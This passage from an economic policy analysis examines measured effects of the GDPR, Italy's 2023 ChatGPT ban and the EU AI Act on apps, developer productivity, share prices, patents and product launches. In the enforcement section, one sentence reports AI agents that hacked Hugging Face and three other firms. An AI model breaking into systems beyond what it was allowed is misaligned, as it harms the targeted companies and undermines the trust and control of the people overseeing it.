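The apps that disappeared were largely junk, as defenders of the law could say, and had about 3% of total usage. But the apps that developers never launched were not all junk. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the number of launches, so developers evidently can't tell beforehand which apps will succeed. If one app in 20 becomes popular and nobody knows which, cutting launches from 200,000 to 100,000 cuts the number of popular apps from 10,000 to 5,000.

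Janßen and colleagues then modelled how much users would eventually lose because of the missing apps. The value users get from apps would fall by 32% if an app's success is completely unpredictable, and by 17.5% if developers can partly predict it. If apps are much closer substitutes than estimated, the loss would be about 13%. The 32% loss comes to $57 billion a year worldwide, or $28.74 per user, but Janßen and colleagues put little weight on the dollar amounts because they could not reliably measure how users respond to prices.

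Most apps are free, so most of this loss would not appear in GDP. App revenue does count toward GDP, and the model implies 30.6% less app usage in the long run. If revenue on Google's platform fell by the same share from its 2019 level of about $96 billion, the loss would be $29 billion, or about 0.03% of world GDP. The effect on GDP would probably be smaller than that, because advertisers would spend much of the money elsewhere.

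### Website revenue, profits and concentration

Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver (2024), in *Regulating Privacy Online*, studied 1,084 firms that counted their visitors with Adobe's software. They compared each site with itself a year earlier and found that recorded page views and revenue from European users both fell by 12%. Users who refuse consent disappear from the records even if they keep shopping, so the firms may have lost data rather than sales. In *Balancing act* (2023), a policy brief from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, Goldberg reports that between 0.6% and 11.7% of users refused. If 11.7% refused, real revenue fell by only 0.4%, but if 0.6% did, nearly all of the 12% drop was a real loss.

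Goldberg and two colleagues also recorded which outside companies, such as advertising networks, received data from 27,000 websites. After enforcement began, sites sharply reduced the number of these vendors they used and kept the biggest ones. Google's share rose from 28.8% to 31.9%, and Facebook's from 3.4% to 3.6%. This supports the argument that regulation favours large firms, but the effect had faded by the end of 2018.

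Studies of company accounts have mixed results. Koski and Valmari compared nearly 267,000 European and American firms and, according to Johnson, found no significant effect on profit margins overall but a 1.9% reduction in data-heavy industries. Chen, Frey and Presidente compared firms in 61 countries by how much their industries sell to the EU. They found that profits fell by 8% and sales by 2% in the exposed firms, but that large IT companies had no significant loss, according to Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen. In those years, Brexit and the slowdown in European manufacturing also hurt firms that sell to Europe, so 2% is probably too high an estimate of the law's effect.

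### Lasting harm and uncounted gains

Some of the GDPR's effects faded within months, and others were still there two years later.

| Outcome | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Venture deals in the EU, compared with the US | 26.1% fewer over the first 11 months | The American pullback eased by the end of 2019 |
| Outside vendors on websites | Fell sharply | Back to earlier levels by the end of 2018 |
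| New apps in Google's store | Down from about 200,000 a quarter to 100,000 | About 60,000 a quarter in 2020 |
| Data stored in Microsoft's cloud by EU firms | Fell, compared with US firms | 26% lower in the second year |

The venture results suggest that investors were partly waiting to see how the law would work. Startups often relied on large platforms for guidance, and companies such as Google and Apple announced their compliance policies only around the time enforcement began. Websites also went back to using outside vendors, and they did so sooner in countries with laxer regulators, which suggests that the burden on business eased partly because privacy protection weakened.

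Johnson cites an estimate by Demirer and colleagues that the law acted like a 20% tax on storing data. That burdened firms, but the EU wanted them to keep less personal data, so the fall in cloud storage is also a sign that the law was working.

According to a Marketing Science Institute summary (MSI, 2023), researchers have written a great deal about the law's unintended harms and very little about its intended benefits. *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation* finds damage to startups, innovation and competition, but a count of harms alone can't show whether the law was worth having.

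The few estimates of the benefits differ. Polish students in one survey valued four of the GDPR's rights at €6.50 a month, or €78 a year, about three times the modelled loss from missing apps. But they were answering a hypothetical question before the law applied, and later surveys of Norwegian students found no increase in their sense of control over their data. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the reduction in apps' requests for sensitive information is worth $1.13 to $11.25 a year to each user, less than the loss they estimate. That range leaves out the law's other protections, including those against data breaches.

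### How far the GDPR resembles an AI safety rule

Johnson describes the GDPR as a "law of the whole economy" because almost every firm holds personal data. AI rules differ in how many firms they apply to.

| | GDPR | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who handles personal data of people in the EU | Frontier developers, with the heaviest duties above $500 million of revenue | Firms that sell or use AI for purposes such as hiring |
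| Does it limit the product? | Yes, by limiting the use of data | No | Yes, through requirements to meet before sale |
| Small firms | Mostly covered | Exempt from the heaviest duties | Mostly covered, with some relief |
| Largest fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue for most breaches |

The GDPR did the most damage to new and small ventures, which it covers along with large companies. A student who writes an app may owe the same basic duties as a bank. SB 53 spares such firms, so the findings on venture deals and app launches are a poor guide to its effects. They are a much better guide to the effects of the EU's high-risk rules and Colorado's repealed law, both written to cover many ordinary businesses.

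The GDPR also reduced what some firms could earn. Just over two-thirds of app revenue came from advertising, which is worth more when the advertiser knows who sees the ads. The GDPR evidence would be directly relevant to a law that limited the data on which AI developers train their models, because that would restrict what they can sell, but less so to a law that only made them publish a safety plan.

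A rule that binds only a few developers could still affect small firms. Startups that build on another company's model depend on it much as app developers depended on Google and Apple in 2018. If a developer responds to a new law by withdrawing a model or changing its terms at the last minute, its customers bear part of the burden. Announcing the requirements early would reduce this risk, but the platforms still left their policies until the end of the GDPR's two-year notice period.

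Enforcement would also differ. Because European regulators couldn't inspect millions of firms, many ignored parts of the GDPR at little risk. A regulator that oversees half a dozen frontier AI developers can check them all. Each developer would probably bear close to the full cost of complying, and the public would be more likely to get the intended protection.

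## What has been measured after rules on AI itself

Few rules written for AI have bound companies long enough for economists to measure the effects. The most closely studied case is the month in 2023 when Italians lost access to ChatGPT, which happened under a privacy law rather than an AI law. Research on the EU AI Act mostly covers the years after the European Commission proposed it but before any company had to obey it.

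### Italy without ChatGPT

In March 2023 OpenAI briefly took ChatGPT offline because a security flaw had exposed users' conversations and personal details. On 30 March Italy's data protection authority, acting under the GDPR, ordered the company to limit its use of Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses the next day. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, describe the decision as largely unexpected, which makes the ban useful to economists because firms had no time to prepare for it.

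In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that the output of Italian developers fell by about 50% in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered.

The 50% fall applies only to the chance that a developer who listed an employer or other organisation published a software release on a given day. About 24 in 1,000 of these developers would normally publish one, and the ban cut that by about 12. Because releases are so rare, the margin of error runs from a fall of roughly 10% to one of 90%. The ban had no significant effect on broader measures, such as the number of code changes, or on developers who listed no organisation. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought that developers had lost time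 getting around the block, since Italian use of tools that hide a user's location rose sharply.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced their first paper and reached a different conclusion. They followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after it. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two days without ChatGPT, and the quality of their work rose. Experienced developers did slightly worse on routine tasks such as fixing bugs. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that novices had been wasting time on wrong answers. They cite a test in which ChatGPT got 52% of 517 programming questions wrong and users missed the errors 39% of the time.

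Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, tracked 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the same ban, during its four weeks and for four weeks after it. They found that losing ChatGPT cut developers' productivity by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Less experienced developers lost the most productivity, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky had found.

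The length of the studies probably explains much of the disagreement. Bonabi and colleagues argue that software takes weeks to design, write and test, so four days is too short to judge a tool. A novice without ChatGPT might make more small changes by hand in the first week and still finish less over the month. The studies also measured different things. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a developer did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues combined new projects, code changes and proposed changes into one measure of output. The longer study is the better guide to lasting effects, but unrelated events had more time to affect its results. Only one country lost ChatGPT, so anything else that slowed Italian programmers that April would look like an effect of the ban.

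Even the larger effect is small for a whole economy. If programmers produce 2% of Italy's output, a 6.4% fall in their output lasting a month costs about 0.01% of a year's GDP, or a little over €200 million. The true figure could be higher because other workers used ChatGPT too, or lower because both studies covered public code, much of which volunteers write.

### A 9% fall in share prices

Bertomeu and colleagues compared the share prices of Italian firms with those of similar firms elsewhere in Europe during Italy's ban on ChatGPT. Italian firms whose work ChatGPT could most easily do or assist, such as professional services and information companies, lost about 9% of their value relative to the comparison firms. Smaller and newer firms lost the most.

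A month without ChatGPT can't explain a fall that large. If a firm is worth 15 times its annual profit, losing a month's profit would reduce its value by only about 0.6%. Investors must have expected longer-lasting harm, or something else must have hurt these firms. Their shares hadn't rebounded two months after the service returned, and Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors remained unsure how Europe would treat AI. That reading supports the argument that regulatory uncertainty does more damage than the rules themselves, but we would also expect no rebound if the ban hadn't caused the fall.

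The Italian stock market as a whole didn't change significantly. This may be because, as the economists suggest, the ban protected large established firms from smaller rivals that were using ChatGPT to catch up. In that case, much of the 9% measures a shift in value between Italian firms and is weak evidence of a loss to Italy.

*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the version of this research published in an accounting journal, focuses on financial analysts. During the ban, analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. Forecasts became less accurate, and the gap between buying and selling prices for shares widened. These results are more convincing than the 9% figure, because comparing analysts of the same company rules out most other explanations.

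### Why a ban says little about safety rules

Unlike a ban, most safety rules add a duty but leave the product on sale. OpenAI got ChatGPT back in Italy by making a few changes, which took four weeks. If the regulator had given it a month's notice, Italians might have had the same protections without losing the service. Most of the harm therefore came from how the regulator enforced the law.

The ban was also easy to get around. Developers could disguise their location or use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, which still worked. Kreitmeir and Raschky say Google's Bard chatbot also remained available, but according to Bertomeu and colleagues, Google didn't launch Bard in the EU until July.

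Italy's experience is more relevant to laws that let a regulator withdraw a model. Since August 2026, one such law has let the European Commission restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The three AI bills in the US Congress would create a similar power. AI systems do far more of a programmer's work than they did in 2023, so an order against a leading model would probably cost more per user than Italy's ban did.

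### The EU AI Act's timetable

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and it became law on 1 August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages. The table below draws on the Commission's *AI Act* web page, Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) and a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

| Date | What applies |
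|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models, which the Commission could not yet enforce |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties and bans; chatbots must tell users that they are AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring (originally August 2026) |
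| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI built into regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The two postponements took effect only six days before the main high-risk duties were due to begin. The Commission proposed them in November 2025, and Parliament adopted its final position on 16 June 2026, according to the European Parliament (2026). The change took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, another law firm's summary. Firms that had prepared on time had spent money more than a year early, which firms that gambled on a delay avoided. The next deadline will be less credible as a result, and no estimate of compliance spending includes this harm from uncertainty.

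The postponement also means nobody has yet had to comply with the most expensive part of the Act, so published estimates of what it will cost firms are still forecasts.

The Commission began enforcement against developers of general-purpose models three weeks after it gained its powers. On 24 August its AI Office sent developers their first formal requests for information, with additional questions for those whose models could pose systemic risks, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

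Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December, over AI agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms.

The Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. National authorities, which will enforce most of the high-risk rules, are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

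### European patents since 2021

The broadest attempt to measure the Act's effect is by Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a discussion paper published by the London School of Economics. They used 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office, about 102,000 of them for AI, and concluded that EU regulation had not suppressed innovation. Defenders of the Act can cite three findings:

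- AI patent applications from the EU were 98% higher in 2021 than their average for 2016 to 2020. The rise was 79% for the US and 102% for the rest of the world.
- The strictness of regulation explained only about 2% of the gap between European and American research spending.
- More American inventors worked on AI patents for European organisations than the other way round.

The first finding can't show what effect the Act had. The "after" period is a single year, 2021, and the Commission proposed the Act only in April of that year. No company had any duty under it until 2025. Work on many of the inventions in those applications had probably begun before the proposal.

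Tomić and Dragičević also compared the EU with a synthetic control made up of the US, Britain, South Korea and Switzerland. The EU's share of patents going to AI was 3.8 percentage points higher than the control's. They then repeated the exercise as if each of 11 other countries had adopted the Act. The EU's result ranked seventh out of 12, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

The EU also paired the Act with a €43 billion programme for computer chips and with research funding. This kind of spending rose so closely with the rules (a correlation above 0.95) that the two researchers could not separate their effects, so they describe their AI result as the effect of rules and subsidies together. The result is not evidence that rules alone would be harmless, and American states that regulate AI rarely offer subsidies on that scale.

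Patents are also a weak measure of progress in AI. Developers of leading models keep much of their work secret, and European law doesn't allow patents on computer programs as such. A European company could fall behind in AI while filing more patents each year.

The 2% figure comes from a comparison of 33 countries from 2005 to 2023, before the Act became law. It measures regulation with an OECD index of how far a country's rules restrict competition in its markets, which has little to do with AI safety. The estimate is also imprecise, ranging from less than zero to 9.7% of the gap. The top of that range would be worth roughly €25 billion of research a year.

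The study attributes much larger shares to Europe's divided capital markets (51%), its mix of industries (48%) and its lower public research spending (34%). The shares of all six causes add up to about 155%, so they overlap. If digital rules are one reason Europe has few large software companies, that effect would be counted under the mix of industries. The finding is still evidence against the claim that regulation explains most of the gap.

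The inventor figures measure how often people work for an organisation across the Atlantic without moving. The study records where inventors live when they apply for a patent, so a French engineer who has moved to San Francisco counts as American, and the figures don't show whether talent is leaving Europe. The numbers are tiny, and the European lead shrank from about 47 patents in 2018 to 22 in 2022 because the number of Europeans' inventions patented by American organisations more than doubled.

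As with the GDPR, American firms are a flawed comparison group, because the EU AI Act also applies to many of them. The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined 2,973 companies and found that 47% of those that mentioned the Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU, according to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026).

### Investors, medical devices and start-ups

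Share prices respond to a proposal at once, which makes them a better measure of its expected effect than patents. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, examines share prices in the days around the April 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act. Shares in firms that already had a large EU presence and were rapidly hiring AI staff did better than others. The effect was stronger for firms with high-risk AI or past experience of compliance. The paper's explanation is that knowing how to deal with EU rules became more valuable.

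This gain is relative to other firms, so it doesn't show that investors expected the Act to help the economy. If the proposal had cut the value of experienced firms by 1% and of all other firms by 3%, the experienced firms would appear to have gained 2%, although every firm had lost. The result fits the argument that rules favour firms that can already afford to comply. The paper also found that experienced firms later earned a larger share of their revenue in the EU when their competitors had less of a presence there.

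Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, tracked regulatory approvals, new patents and venture funding for AI medical devices over six years. They found no sustained, statistically significant change after the EU announced the Act in 2021, except for a difference between EU and other countries in one of their four data sources. This is reassuring about the effect of the announcement, but companies had little reason to change their plans at that point. Medical devices already needed clearance in Europe, and the Act's own duties on AI inside them won't begin until August 2028.

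Europe seems to have done worst on start-ups. After April 2021 the number of new AI companies fell in the EU relative to the US. The prospect of the Act may have put founders off, since a new company has no compliance staff and has to plan years ahead. But ChatGPT's release in November 2022 also set off a boom centred on California, where most of the leading developers and their investors already were. Higher interest rates hurt start-ups in the same period, and Europe's had less capital to fall back on. These counts can't separate the effects of the three causes.

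Venture funding figures are even harder to interpret because a few deals dominate them, and one large deal could hide the effect of a law or be mistaken for it. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that very large deals made up about 73% of the value of global AI investment. Computing infrastructure appeared to take 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, but the share falls to 28% when only EU member states are counted. Most of the difference came from a single entry in the data.

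There seem to be no published estimates of how American state AI laws have affected investment, share prices or the use of AI. California's SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, and Colorado replaced its law before it took effect. SB 53 will be difficult to study even with more time, because its main duties fall on a handful of companies that all also sell in states without such a law, so economists will have no similar group to compare them with.

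### AI products that reached Europe late

Levine's claim that the EU AI Act is dissuading developers from launching in Europe is easier to check, because launch dates are public.

| Product | Launch in the US | Launch in the EU | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, Google's chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Under 4 months |
| Claude, Anthropic's chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta AI, an assistant in WhatsApp and Instagram | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
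| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months |
| Llama 3.2 models that can interpret images, from Meta | September 2024 | Meta's licence excluded EU companies | Indefinite |

Products reached Europe late, but the AI Act is at most an indirect cause. Every EU launch in the table came before August 2025, when the Act's duties on general-purpose models began. Ireland's privacy regulator held up Bard under the GDPR, and the same law delayed Meta AI. Apple blamed its delay on the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Anthropic and OpenAI gave no detailed reasons. Levine could reply that companies were anticipating the AI Act. FII Institute's *Politics is local but AI is everywhere* does say that the largest open-source developer held back European releases in 2024 and 2025 over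 regulatory risk.

The delays probably cost Europe little. Europeans who couldn't use Claude in late 2023 could use ChatGPT. If AI adds 1.5% to the EU's output by 2035, a five-month delay in all of Europe's use of AI would cost a total of about 0.6% of one year's output by then, using the same calculation as for the United States earlier. Late launches of individual products would cost a small part of that. Meta's licence may have mattered more to European developers who wanted to build on its models, although they could download similar models from other companies.

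Small developers report heavier losses. In a February 2026 survey by ACT, a trade group for app developers, 58% of developers in the EU and Britain said regulation had delayed a launch. They put their average annual loss at €94,000 to €322,000 per firm, according to TechRound's *Experts Comment*. That would be 5 to 16% of sales for a company that sells €2 million a year. The FII Institute, a Saudi non-profit, gives similar figures, probably from the same survey, and adds that a third of the developers had removed features to comply.

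These answers are weak evidence of what the Act has cost. The developers judged for themselves what had caused each delay, and firms that dislike a rule have a reason to blame it. Some of the developers are British and have to follow the Act only if they sell in the EU. The high-risk duties that worry small firms most had not yet taken effect, so any losses they caused came from preparing for them or not knowing whether they would apply.

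Confusion about the Act's scope seems to be common. The FII Institute reports that the Commission expected 5 to 15% of AI systems to count as high-risk, but nearly a third of European AI start-ups in one study thought theirs would. If the Commission is right, many start-ups have been planning for duties they will never have, and clearer guidance could save them that expense without weakening the law.
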